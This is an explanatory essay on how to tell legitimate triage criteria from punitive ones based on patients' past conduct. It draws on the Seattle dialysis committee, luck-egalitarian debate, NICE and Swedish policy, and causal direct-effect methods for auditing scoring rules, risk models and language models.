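# Telling legitimate triage criteria from punitive ones in AI-assisted allocation of scarce care

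## What makes a triage criterion punitive

Triage is the ranking of patients for care when a hospital or health system cannot treat all of them at once, or at all. Emergency departments do it every day, transplant networks do it to allocate organs, and health authorities wrote rules for allocating ventilators this way during the COVID-19 pandemic. An old statement of the ideal comes from Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, who treated the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction". *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, by the physician Sanjay Basu (2026), quotes that line as a standard for the software that now does part of the sorting.

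A triage criterion is a fact about a patient that a rule uses to raise or lower that patient's priority. A criterion is punitive if it lowers priority because of past conduct or character by more than the effect on the patient's need or expected benefit justifies. Expected benefit is the predicted gain from treating a patient compared with not treating them, for example in the chance of survival. A rule can therefore take past conduct into account without being punitive.

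### Two patients and one kidney

Suppose one donor kidney becomes available and suits two patients equally well. They are the same age, equally ill, and have waited equally long. Patient A never drank much, while Patient B drank heavily for years but has stopped. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave language models (AI systems that read and write text) a similar case, in which Patient B either stopped or continued drinking after the diagnosis.

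B's drinking could enter the ranking as evidence about survival. Years of alcohol may have damaged B's heart or liver, so B may get fewer years from the kidney. This is a factual claim that data can refute. *Pretransplant and Posttransplant Alcohol Consumption and Outcomes in Kidney Transplantation* (Jung, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) followed 907 Korean kidney recipients for a median of about six years and found no significant difference between drinkers and non-drinkers in graft failure, rejection or death. But it is weak evidence about a patient like B, because only 83 of the recipients were heavy drinkers and only 21 recipients died. The estimate for graft failure among heavy drinkers was compatible with anything from half the risk of non-drinkers to almost four times that risk. *Pancreas Transplant Recipients with and Without Pretransplant Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) did find a difference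 in survival. It matched 439 recipients who had a documented alcohol use disorder with 439 who did not, and within three years 15.1% of those with the disorder had died, against 8.5% of those without. Anyone who wants to use drinking as evidence about survival therefore needs figures for the organ and the kind of drinking in question.

The drinking could also count as evidence about what B will do after the operation. A kidney recipient has to take anti-rejection drugs and keep coming to appointments, and a relapse might interfere with both. The ethics committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the US transplant network, accepts this reason within limits in *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* (2021), a white paper without the force of policy. The committee holds that a transplant program may consider harmful behavior that is ongoing,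 untreated and likely to compromise the transplant, but that a history of such behavior should not by itself disqualify a patient who has dealt with it. B has stopped drinking, so the history alone should not exclude B. The committee also concedes that there are few reliable predictors of adherence and that clinicians judge it inconsistently, which makes this reason hard to apply.

The drinking could instead count as fault, on the reasoning that B helped cause the illness and so A deserves the kidney more. Nothing about the future affects this judgment. If tests show that B's heart and liver are sound, the worry about survival goes away, and if B has been sober for ten years, so does most of the worry about relapse, but the judgment of fault doesn't change. Only this use of the drinking is punitive. Some philosophers and many members of the public still think it is justified, and their argument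 needs separate discussion.

Actual rules tend to blend the three, so the size of the deduction matters. For example, a hypothetical scoring rule might give one point for each percentage point of predicted five-year graft survival. If B's history lowers the prediction from 85% to 82%, a three-point deduction matches the drop in expected benefit. A ten-point deduction includes a seven-point penalty, even if the rule's author calls it something else.

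### The usual grounds for priority

Fault is one of many grounds on which people have ranked patients. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assessed eight principles, most of which fall under six familiar headings:

- Urgency: emergency rooms take the sickest patients first, and transplant systems have done the same with livers and hearts.
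- Expected benefit: organ allocation gives weight to how well a donor's tissue matches the recipient's, because the match affects the prognosis.
- Waiting time: the US kidney system of 2009 ranked patients mainly by how long they had waited.
- Equal chances: some authorities have distributed vaccines by lottery.
- Usefulness to others: in an influenza pandemic, workers who make the vaccine may get it early, because their work saves other people.
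- Desert, the idea that people should get what their conduct has earned them, good or bad: a person who once donated an organ may move up the list for one.

Persad and colleagues call the last of these reciprocity and note that many people call it desert. Their examples include past organ donors, volunteers in vaccine research, and people whose healthy habits reduced their need for care. In the kidney case, with one kidney and two patients, a bonus for A's healthy living has the same effect as an equal deduction for B's drinking, so a rule can be punitive even if it only adds points.

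They classify a related policy under usefulness: priority for people who agree to improve their health and so use fewer resources later. Both policies may concern the same behavior, such as not drinking, but a promise to stop drinking concerns what treatment will achieve, while a reward for never having started is based on past conduct.

Persad and colleagues deny that any value-free medical criteria exist, so a criterion isn't legitimate simply because it is medical. Medical tests can show how long a patient is likely to live with a new liver, but somebody still has to decide whether it should go to the patient likely to live longest or to the sickest. A criterion can also be unfair without punishing anyone. They reject waiting time, for instance, because it favors people with the money, information and free time to join a queue early.

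### The Seattle dialysis committee

The best-known attempt to rank patients by their worth took place in Seattle. In 1960 the physician Belding Scribner devised a tube that let doctors connect a patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly, which made chronic kidney failure, until then fatal, treatable. According to *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010), the dialysis center that opened in January 1962 had three machines and room for about nine patients. The county medical society appointed seven anonymous, unpaid citizens to choose them: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon.

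The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described the committee's work in *Life* magazine. Doctors first removed candidates who were medically unsuitable, and recommended rejecting children and anyone over 45. They gave the committee no guidelines for choosing among the rest. The members considered drawing straws, then settled on a list of factors that included sex, marital status, number of dependents, income, net worth, education, occupation and "future potential". They also restricted the treatment to residents of Washington State, on the grounds that state taxpayers had funded the research.

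Alexander reconstructed one debate from the members' memories. Five candidates competed for two places. The surgeon was impressed that one man's doctor had mentioned his church work, and took it as a sign of "character and moral strength". When the members discussed whose family would cope better without him, the state official objected that this seemed to be "placing a penalty on the very people" who had been most provident. The committee chose the churchgoing businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. It passed over a chemist, an accountant, and a housewife whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle.

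Some of these judgments of worth had a forward-looking purpose. The labor leader wanted patients with the willpower to keep to the diet and the treatment, because a patient who gave up would have used a place that someone else needed. His aim was respectable, but he took a man's having some religion and a large family as evidence of willpower, and so he brought a judgment of character into the ranking. He was using religion as a proxy, a recorded fact that stands in for another, and with five patients on the machines nobody could have known whether churchgoers kept to the diet any better.

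Christopher Blagg, a former director of the center, estimates in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* that the committee saw about 80 medically suitable candidates between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60. Its method still drew heavy criticism. *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* (Ross, 2012) recounts that critics called the committee a "God panel". The most quoted attack came in 1967 from David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, who wrote in a law review that the committee measured people by middle-class suburban values and that the Pacific Northwest was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They did not know which method was best, but they thought any of the alternatives they had examined was better than comparing candidates' social worth case by case.

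Selection for dialysis ended because funding became available, and criticism of the Seattle policy was only partly responsible for that funding. Ross presents the 1972 federal program, which paid for the treatment of kidney failure, as a response to the policy. *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement* (Rettig, 1991) gives a more complicated history. The National Kidney Foundation had a full-time lobbyist in Washington, local newspapers carried stories about patients who needed dialysis, and the number of people on dialysis grew from under 1,000 to about 10,000 in the years before the law passed. In Seattle itself, the committee had stopped selecting patients in 1971, once state money, insurance and donations covered everyone eligible.

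Their influence on later rules is clearer. When advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted guidance on ventilators in 2009, they cited the "public firestorm" over Seattle and, as Sanford reports, rejected ranking people by their overall worth to society. They left open whether to prioritize workers essential to the pandemic response, which they considered highly controversial. The American Medical Association (AMA) now goes further in *Allocating limited health care resources*, an opinion in its code of ethics that rules out both social worth and "patient contribution to illness".

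### Three kinds of AI system

Software that ranks patients comes in three broad kinds, and a punitive criterion gets into each by a different route.

A published scoring formula adds up points for recorded facts. Transplant networks use such formulas, and many triage plans of the COVID-19 period relied on one called SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which scores how badly a patient's organs are failing. People write the formula and a computer applies it. A penalty enters as a written rule, for example a line that subtracts points for a history of drug use, and anyone who reads the formula can find it. Persad and colleagues observed that a points system could include any of their simple principles, since the principle only has to be translated into points. Desert can be translated into points just as urgency can.

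A penalty enters a trained risk model as a learned correlation rather than a written rule. Developers give the model thousands of past records, and it fits the patterns that predict the outcome they chose, such as admission to intensive care. McDonnell, Idler and Wilk (2024), in *Exploring Early Barriers to Kidney Transplant*, interviewed 39 professionals who care for dialysis patients. Most said that they refer every patient for transplant evaluation, yet in practice they directed their limited time, teaching and advocacy toward "ideal" patients, and compliance was part of that ideal. A model trained to predict who gets a referral would learn this preference directly. A model trained on survival could learn it indirectly, because patients who received less help may have died sooner, and the model would register those earlier deaths as a poor prognosis.

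A language model reads the record itself, including doctors' and nurses' free-text notes, so the wording of a note can introduce a penalty. "Refuses to stop drinking" and "still drinking, no treatment offered so far" may describe the same patient on the same day, but the first is more likely to lead to a lower ranking. Researchers call wording that conveys doubt, blame or contempt toward the patient stigmatizing language. As early as 1962, Alexander pointed out that each candidate's own physician wrote the case history, that some doctors write better than others, and that the committee had no obvious way to avoid being swayed by the writing.

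Much of this software is already used in emergency care. Basu reports that programs that estimate urgency are spreading through emergency departments, nurse telephone lines and patient portals, and people also consult chatbots at home before they see anyone. The first estimate can determine whether a patient reaches a clinician quickly or waits in an inbox.

The predictions are fairly good. In a systematic review, Ashour (2026) combined four studies of adult emergency departments and obtained an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. This means that if one patient went on to deteriorate and another did not, the model would give the first a higher score about 87 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarizes a study of actual use by Taylor and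 colleagues, in which nurses with an AI tool identified critical-care patients more accurately and patients moved through the department faster. Ashour is cautious about the evidence overall, since few researchers have validated their models at outside hospitals and a good AUC does not establish that patients fare better.

A high AUC does not establish that a model is free of penalties, because the AUC averages over all pairs of patients. If former heavy drinkers make up 2% of a hospital's patients, a model could rank all of them too low and its AUC would hardly change. Deterioration is also a measure of urgency, so a model that predicts it well may be of little use for identifying who would gain most from a scarce treatment.

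Human triage is a flawed standard for comparison. Basu describes an audit of more than 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments that used the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale widely used in US hospitals. The assigned level was wrong in 32.2% of visits, usually because it was too urgent. It was not urgent enough in 3.3% of visits, and this error was about 19% more common for Black patients than for White patients. Training a model to reproduce those levels also trains it to reproduce the errors.

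### Disability and quality of life

Even if a hospital removed every judgment of fault from its rule, its model and its notes, some patients would still rank lower for a reason unrelated to need or the chance of survival. Many health economists measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by a weight, normally between 0 and 1, for health-related quality of life. Suppose a treatment gives each of two patients ten more years. The first is in full health apart from the illness, with a weight of 1, and gains ten QALYs. The second has a lasting disability to which the scale assigns a weight of 0.7, so that patient gains only seven and ranks lower.

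Supporters of the method do not see this as a penalty. Ross tells the Seattle story as a cautionary tale, but in the same article recommends QALYs as a standardized and fair way to get the most health from limited resources. The AMA forbids ranking patients by their contribution to their illness and in the same paragraph permits ranking by "change in quality of life". Both positions are consistent, because a low weight does not imply that the patient is at fault. For the same reason, a ban on judging fault does not protect disabled patients from a low weight. Legislators have addressed that protection separately. The OPTN white paper lists at least sixteen US states that had passed laws by April 2021 against discrimination in transplantation based on physical or intellectual disability.

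## Whether a patient's responsibility for illness may count

The AMA forbids doctors from ranking patients by how much they contributed to their own illness, but many philosophers defend the practice. Anyone writing a triage rule has to take a side before choosing criteria, because that choice determines whether to remove a penalty for past drinking as a mistake or decide how large it should be. The dispute is about backward-looking responsibility, which means holding patients to account for having caused their illness.

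### The case for counting fault

Many defenders start from luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unfair when they come from luck and less unfair, or not unfair at all, when they come from choice. *From Sufficient Health to Sufficient Responsibility* credits the philosopher Ronald Dworkin with distinguishing brute luck from option luck. Brute luck covers misfortunes people cannot control, such as a lightning strike or a childhood illness. Option luck covers the results of gambles they chose to take. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), writes that in the ideal luck egalitarian society, people's prospects differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which they can reasonably be held responsible.

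In a hypothetical triage case, two patients have equal need for the last intensive care bed and the same chance of survival. One fell ill by brute luck and the other by smoking heavily for decades. A luck egalitarian considers it less unjust for the smoker to go without, because that loss would come at least partly from a choice, while the other patient would be worse off through no fault of their own. The argument doesn't depend on anger at smokers or a wish to make them suffer.

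Fairness to people who were careful is a more familiar version of the same thought. Juth (2025), in *Människovärde i medicinsk etik* ("Human dignity in medical ethics"), imagines two drivers arriving together at an emergency department with room for only one. One drove off the road drunk and the other skidded on an oil spill. Juth thinks many people spontaneously favor the second driver, at least if both run a similar risk of dying without treatment.

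Deterrence is a separate reason to count responsibility, because it concerns other people's future conduct. If smokers knew they would rank lower, some might quit. Cappelen and Norheim (2005), in *Responsibility in health care*, point out that this reason disappears wherever behavior doesn't respond to incentives, while the argument from fairness remains. Deterrence seems unlikely to work in triage. If the risk of lung cancer hasn't persuaded someone to quit, a lower place in a future queue for a ventilator probably won't either. A penalty that a risk model has learned from old records deters nobody, since patients don't know it exists. Even if deterrence did work, lowering a patient's priority only to deter others would still be punitive.

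### Cappelen and Norheim's limited version

Cappelen and Norheim think people should answer for their choices, but they deny that this means bearing whatever consequences follow. Two people may smoke the same amount for the same number of years, and only one gets cancer. The difference between them is luck, so a theory that objects to luck should not leave the sick one worse off because of it. They combine accountability for choices with the principle that people who make the same choices should have the same outcomes.

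Their solution is a tax on the risky product, set, for example, to raise as much as smoking adds to the cost of treatment. Suppose that 1,000 people smoke equally heavily and need 50 extra operations as a result, at $20,000 each, or $1 million in all. A tax of $1,000 per smoker would cover the bill. If patients paid for their own operations instead, 50 smokers would pay $20,000 each and the other 950 would pay nothing for the same conduct. People should therefore be held responsible when they buy the product, "not at the sick bed or beside the road accident victim".

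Cappelen and Norheim's reasoning applies with even more force to triage, although they assume in this example that everyone gets the best available treatment, and a tobacco tax cannot produce a donor organ. A lower place in the queue affects only those smokers who fell ill, and they may die because of it. Someone who accepts both principles should tax tobacco and leave smoking history out of the ranking, except where it predicts the result of treatment. In *A Framework for Luck Egalitarianism in Health and Healthcare*, Andreas Albertsen and Carl Knight also conclude that luck egalitarianism need not lead to policies that treat people differently because of their choices.

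Luck egalitarianism is hard to apply in policy. Björk, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Better in theory than in practise?*, compare policies that act before anyone falls ill with policies that act afterwards, and find both flawed by the theory's own standards.

### Objections and replies

Much unhealthy behavior is only partly voluntary. In *Vårdens svåra val* ("The hard choices of health care", 1995), a Swedish government commission observed that people usually take up smoking, heavy drinking and poor diets early in life, that these habits are more common among people with less education and lower social status, and that heredity contributes to alcoholism and excess weight. Giving such patients lower priority could widen class differences. A luck egalitarian can reply that the theory already excuses people for what they cannot control. The economist John Roemer, whom Cappelen and Norheim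 recommend on this point, proposed comparing people's conduct only with that of others in similar circumstances. This is a good answer in principle, but to apply it a hospital would need to know each patient's upbringing, social class and genes. Even full knowledge might not settle how much blame a patient deserves. Juth considers a smoker whose genes raise the risk of lung cancer. The smoker did not choose those genes, which suggests less blame, but one could also argue that people have a duty to learn about their inherited risks and act accordingly.

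Clinicians can also rarely tell how much of one patient's illness the behavior caused. Suppose a habit doubles the risk of a disease, from 10 in 1,000 people to 20 in 1,000. About half of the 20 patients with the habit would have fallen ill anyway, and nothing in their records shows which half. A more accurate risk model doesn't help, because it predicts who will fall ill without explaining why a particular patient did. Cappelen and Norheim reply that a tax requires only evidence that people who make a choice face a higher risk than otherwise identical people who don't. That evidence may be enough for a tax, which every smoker pays, but a triage penalty applies to one patient at a time. Some behavior also raises one risk while lowering another. Juth notes that sexual abstinence makes breast cancer more likely and cervical cancer less likely, and asks whether a nun should get lower priority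 for treatment of the first and higher priority for the second.

Someone, probably doctors, would also have to investigate fault. Patients know far more about their own past than their doctors do, so, as Cappelen and Norheim warn, doctors would have to pry, and would then enforce the penalty against people who had come to them for care. Patients who expected a penalty might hide their drinking or drug use and get worse treatment as a result. A hospital could have a committee or software rank patients instead. Patients would still have a reason to hide things if the software read their medical records, because those records depend on what patients tell their doctors.

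Critics also suspect that these penalties follow social disapproval more closely than risk. Proposals usually target smoking, drinking, drugs and diet, and seldom mention other voluntary risks such as skiing, foreign travel or firefighting. Juth adds that people sometimes treat such activities as reasons for higher priority. In World Health Organization figures that Cappelen and Norheim reproduce, low fruit and vegetable intake accounted for 3.9% of the disease burden in developed countries and physical inactivity for 3.3%, compared with 1.8% for illicit drugs and 0.8% for unsafe sex. These shares depend on how common a behavior is as well as how dangerous it is, so they cannot serve as a scale of penalties. Still, a rule that penalizes drug use and ignores inactivity needs some justification other than total harm. Björk and colleagues believe that a careful definition of imprudent action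 can at least partly answer the charge of arbitrariness, but a rule-maker who adopted one would have to apply it to skiers as well.

The most serious objection to counting fault is that it abandons careless patients. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who named luck egalitarianism, argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that refusing to help people whose gambles went badly fails to treat them with equal respect and concern. Negligent drivers, Anderson wrote, "don't deserve to die from a denial of health care". Cappelen and Norheim describe a similar humanitarian objection, that people in real need have a claim to help whatever the cause, as long as helping them does not require an unacceptable sacrifice. They also cite the philosopher John Harris's 1995 article *Could we hold people responsible for their own adverse health?* among the works that reject responsibility as an important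 criterion.

A defender can reply that triage always leaves somebody without treatment. A hospital with one bed and two patients has to refuse one of them, so if it refuses a negligent driver, it doesn't abandon that driver as a hospital with empty beds would. This answers Anderson's example well, but it doesn't show that fault is the right way to choose. Tsiakiri (2025), in *Why a responsibility sensitive healthcare system is not disrespectful*, protects the careless in another way, by counting responsibility only for care above a threshold of basic needs. Staying alive is presumably a basic need, so Tsiakiri's version would not apply to ventilators or donor livers. *Responsibility and disrespect*, a 2026 reply, contests parts of Tsiakiri's defense.

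It is also hard to say what penalty would be proportionate to a patient's fault. *Rationing, Responsibility, and Vaccination during COVID-19* draws on the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's point that luck egalitarians need a "principle of stakes", an account of which consequences should follow from which choices. Even someone who thinks that careless people should bear some consequences may not think that they should die. This problem and the difficulty of measuring what caused one patient's illness together seem the strongest reason to keep fault out of triage, because they apply even if luck egalitarianism is true.

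### Counting behavior only for its effect on treatment

Many doctors and official bodies take an intermediate position, on which behavior may count only for forward-looking reasons, meaning reasons about what treatment will achieve from now on. Cappelen and Norheim give the examples of continued smoking, which worsens the results of coronary bypass surgery, and continued drug injection, which can reinfect a replaced heart valve. Sobriety requirements for liver transplants have the same official rationale.

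This position ignores blame. The Swedish commission's examples included an athlete who trains hard too soon after an operation, and nobody regards training as a vice. The commission also referred to smokers' and alcoholics' inability to change, so a patient who cannot stop smoking or drinking may rank as low as one who refuses to. Some people will find that harsh, but it follows from looking only at results. It is also a good reason to offer patients help with stopping before lowering their priority.

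Separating past from future behavior is complicated because future behavior eventually becomes past behavior. Juth describes a patient who promises to stop smoking for a month before a knee operation but fails. Swedish hospitals may demand that the patient stop but may not lower the patient's priority for past conduct, and Juth considers it unclear what they should do. One reasonable answer is to consider the smoking and the broken promise separately. Recent smoking may raise the risk of complications, and surgeons can take that risk into account or postpone the operation. The broken promise should count only if it helps predict what the patient will do next.

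### What NICE and Sweden decided

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund. It makes recommendations for groups of patients and does not rank individuals. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care* (Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2011) quotes its 2008 policy on self-caused illness. The policy barred NICE from issuing guidance that led to patients being denied care for conditions that were, or might have been, "dependent on their behaviour". NICE could consider the behavior if it was likely to continue and could make a treatment less clinically effective or less cost-effective.

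Shah and colleagues give three reasons for the policy: the health service should distribute care by need, not desert; it is often impossible to tell whether a particular patient's behavior caused the condition; and penalties could discriminate by sex or income, since some risks are concentrated in male occupations or among poor people.

The policy also ruled out favoring patients because they were not to blame for their illness. In 2008 NICE recommended the drug pemetrexed for mesothelioma, a cancer mostly caused by exposure to asbestos at work. A local health authority appealed, alleging that the committee had favored these patients because of how they fell ill. The appeal panel accepted the committee's assurance that it had noted the cause but had not used it, and dismissed the point.

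NICE replaced the document in January 2020. *Our principles* now states that NICE does not change its normal approach when a patient's behavior may have caused their condition, and it keeps the exception for behavior that is likely to continue and make treatment less effective. The substance is nearly the same, but the wording is weaker because it commits NICE only to its normal approach and no longer explicitly prohibits denying care. It also gives no reasons. NICE announced that the new principles did not change its existing methods. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, compared the documents and found the new one much shorter, more concerned with procedure, and not transparent about the values behind NICE's decisions. Someone drafting a triage rule can use the current wording, but the old document gives better reasons for the rule.

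Sweden's equivalent is the "ethical platform" that parliament adopted in 1997. Its three principles, in order of rank, are equal human dignity, need and solidarity, and cost-effectiveness. The statute does not mention self-inflicted illness. The more specific ban comes from the 1995 commission, which held that neither the degree of self-infliction nor differences in lifestyle should in principle lead to worse treatment. Besides the points about heredity and class, the commission argued that knowledge of what causes disease keeps changing, and many people began smoking before the link with lung cancer was widely known. It also argued that the boundary of self-inflicted illness risks being arbitrary, and gave the example of an injury during daily exercise. The commission considered higher priority for people harmed by asbestos, drunk drivers or war service, but rejected that too because it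 thought money was a better form of compensation.

The platform has not been replaced. The provision moved into a new Health and Medical Services Act in 2017, and Socialutskottet's *Prioriteringar inom hälso- och sjukvården*, a parliamentary committee report of March 2026, sets out the same three principles in the same order. Some have challenged the ban on counting fault. Juth reports that in 2007 the national center for priority setting suggested considering a responsibility principle, which provoked a lively debate but led to no revision. Sandman (2025), in a presentation on the platform and prevention, still found some uncertainty about how to weigh patients' own responsibility and suggested a review.

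Juth also questions whether equal dignity can support the ban. If equal dignity means only that like cases deserve like treatment, it leaves open whether a drunk driver and a sober one are alike. Supporters need a further premise, for example that health is so basic that people have a claim to care whatever their moral record. Anyone who copies the Swedish rule should state that premise, because an appeal to dignity alone won't persuade people who think fault is relevant.

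### How much weight public opinion deserves

Some members of the public want patients with self-inflicted illness to rank lower. A rule-maker might feel bound by that view, since the public pays for the health system and is subject to its rules. But it is hard to establish what people want. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (2025), a survey about donor livers, 76.5% of respondents would give priority to patients with lower predicted alcohol use. The question concerned future drinking, which affects how well a transplant works, so this result may not show support for punishing drinkers. Even more respondents, 92.9%, favored patients with a better chance of survival, and only 24.7% would use predicted criminality. The pattern suggests that many respondents were thinking about medical results. The paper leaves it to later research to separate concern about results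 from judgments of responsibility.

Interviews may be better suited to that question. In *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients*, Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog (2026) asked Dutch participants to think aloud about who should get scarce surgery, which records people's reasons as well as their choices.

Even a clear majority in favor of counting responsibility would not show that it should count. Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025), in *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, surveyed 301 people over three years about two patients of different ages and found that 63% favored the younger patient, 20% favored the older one and 17% wanted equal chances. The Swedish commission regarded ranking by chronological age as discrimination, while Juth reports that Norway and the Netherlands allow age to count on grounds of fairness. The survey cannot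 settle which of these countries is right. Nor can a survey establish how much of one patient's illness came from drinking, however many people would penalize drinkers.

NICE has treated public opinion as advice. According to Shah and colleagues, its Citizens Council brought together thirty members of the public for three days to discuss specific questions, and the institute's board made the final decisions. This approach seems about right for triage. The public's considered views can help a rule-maker choose among defensible rules, but they should not override protections against discrimination or replace evidence about causes.

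### The rule-maker's options

A rule-maker can decide never to count fault. This means treating the drunk driver and the driver who hit the oil as equals, drawing lots if nothing else separates them, and giving blameless patients no bonus. The rule-maker may still use behavior to predict what treatment will achieve, but must then show that each deduction matches the expected loss of benefit. This option is compatible with believing that people are responsible for their choices, and with taxing tobacco. NICE and Sweden have both chosen it, and it has the best support because it avoids measurements of fault that hospitals cannot make.

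The rule could instead count fault only to break ties. How often fault mattered would then depend on how the rule defined a tie. A system that predicts survival to a tenth of a percentage point will rarely give two patients the same estimate, so fault will rarely matter. If the same system spreads patients evenly over three broad bands, about one pair in three will tie, and fault may decide all of those cases. The hospital would need evidence of fault for every patient, since anyone might end up in a tie. A patient who lost a tie because of fault would lose any chance of the bed. A lottery would avoid this penalty, and a weighted lottery, which the survey by Yang and colleagues suggests the public might accept for age, would at least leave the patient at fault with a chance.

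Counting fault in proportion is the most demanding option. The rule-maker has to set a maximum penalty and then estimate, for each patient, how voluntary the behavior was and what share of the illness it caused. Suppose the maximum is ten points, with one point equal to one percentage point of predicted survival, and the deduction is ten times the voluntary share times the causal share. If both shares are 0.5, the patient loses 2.5 points. But if the evidence allows a voluntary share from 0.2 to 0.8 and a causal share from 0.3 to 0.9, the deduction could range from 0.6 to 7.2 points. The rule-maker would also have to accept giving some treatment to patients who are less likely to survive with it, because the patients who would have gained more were at fault.

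## Five checks on a proposed criterion before it is coded

Rule-makers who decide never to count fault still have to check draft rules for it, because a draft rule rarely labels a deduction as a penalty. Its supporters usually give a medical reason and may not know how much of that reason is blame. In the focus groups of *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, one participant complained about people who need an organ "due to negligence", while another defended passing over alcoholics, smokers and drug users "due to their worse prognosis". Both would rank much the same patients lower. Everett, Maslen and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility*, point out that a policy about prognosis can look like one about blame. A policy about blame can also look like one about prognosis, so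 examining how a rule changes patients' priority is safer than asking why it was written. Rule-makers who do count fault need the same examination to find out how large their penalty is.

### Two routes from behavior to priority

A diagram with arrows from causes to effects can show how past behavior affects priority. Behavior can affect priority through need and expected benefit, as when heart damage from drinking makes surgery riskier. It can also affect priority directly, as when a rule subtracts points for drinking even though the patient's heart is sound. If the direct arrow from behavior to priority lowers a patient's priority, the criterion is punitive.

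The strength of that arrow is the direct effect:

direct effect = E[priority | do(behavior = 1), need = n, benefit = b] − E[priority | do(behavior = 0), need = n, benefit = b]

Priority is the patient's score, and patients with higher scores go first. E stands for expected value, here the average score of patients who fit the description in the brackets, and the vertical bar means "given". Behavior is 1 if the patient engaged in the conduct and 0 if not. The letters n and b stand for levels of need and expected benefit, and have the same values on both sides of the minus sign. A result of −15 means the conduct lowers a patient's score by 15 points beyond any effect of need or benefit. A result of zero means the conduct affects the score only through need and benefit. A tester should repeat the calculation for several values of n and b, since a rule might penalize only some patients, such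 as those who are less ill.

The term do(...) means setting the behavior to 1 or 0, rather than comparing patients who drank with patients who didn't. People who drank may differ in other ways that affect their rank, and a simple comparison includes the effects of those differences. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) give the example of an invented employer who hires 5.95% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.15% of those without. The employer's penalty for convictions doesn't show in these rates because almost all the applicants with convictions are men, and the employer favors men. If convictions were spread randomly across men and women, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with a conviction and 12.5% of people without one.

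Judea Pearl, who developed much of this notation, uses a slightly stricter definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013). He also sets the intermediate facts by intervention, and calls the result a controlled direct effect. This makes no difference when testing a written formula, because the tester can type in any values. The difference matters in an audit of past decisions. Among patients with the same predicted gain, former drinkers will probably be younger on average, because youth offsets the effect of drinking on predicted gain. If the hospital also favors young patients for a separate reason, the former drinkers' youth can hide a penalty for drinking.

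### Where the method comes from

Pearl illustrates direct effects with disputes over hiring. In 1996 a US appeals court held that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". An applicant's sex may influence their qualifications, and qualifications may influence hiring, but sex must not influence hiring directly. In triage, past conduct corresponds to sex, and need and expected benefit correspond to qualifications. The analogy only helps with measuring a direct effect. Discrimination law generally protects people from discrimination based on sex or race but not past drinking, so keeping a direct effect of drinking out of triage has to be justified on other grounds, such as the difficulty of measuring fault.

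Pearl also extended the definition to path-specific effects, which travel along any chosen set of routes. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along disallowed routes, and hold that the setting determines which routes are disallowed. For example, a physical fitness test may be a fair way to choose construction workers but not accountants. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) gives a method for removing only the unfair part of an influence from a model's predictions. As *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) observes, this approach leaves institutions to decide which routes to accept.

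Disallowing every route would be a mistake. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains that doing so amounts to a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, under which the sensitive fact may not affect the decision at all. A hospital that applied this standard to drinking would have to ignore heart damage caused by alcohol but count the same damage caused by a virus.

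Rule-makers may also have to consider routes other than need and benefit. Suppose a rule gives points for waiting time, and a patient lost points because the hospital refused to list them while they were still drinking. The formula above would count the lost points as part of the penalty, because it holds only need and benefit fixed. A rule-maker who thinks the delay was justified would have to hold waiting time fixed too, and should say so. It helps to have clinicians draw the diagram before anyone analyzes data. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) did this for heart failure, and used the experts' diagram as the standard for judging diagrams that algorithms had inferred from patient records.

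Data alone can't replace the diagram. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "resolving variable" for a fact that a protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Its example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than men because women applied to more competitive departments. The choice of department is a resolving variable if we regard it as the applicant's own. Need and expected benefit have the same role in triage. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, in general, no fairness measure based only on observed data can establish whether a predictor also uses a route we don't accept. An auditor who has only past records must therefore make assumptions about what caused what. An auditor who has the rule itself can change an input and see how the score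 changes, although with a language model this means altering whole patient records.

Conduct can also enter a rule through a proxy. Since 2018 the UK has allocated livers with the Transplant Benefit Score, which includes hepatitis C status as an input. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* points out that this input carries two kinds of information. The virus can return and damage the new liver, but infection is also more common among people who inject drugs. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz use the term "proxy discrimination" when a feature is predictive because of its association with a protected characteristic. By analogy, hepatitis C status would be a proxy for drug use to the extent that it predicts outcomes only because it identifies people who inject. Even then it might predict a real risk, since injecting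 after a transplant can do harm. A reviewer can use the formula to separate the two by holding need and expected benefit fixed, changing the hepatitis C status, and checking whether the score changes.

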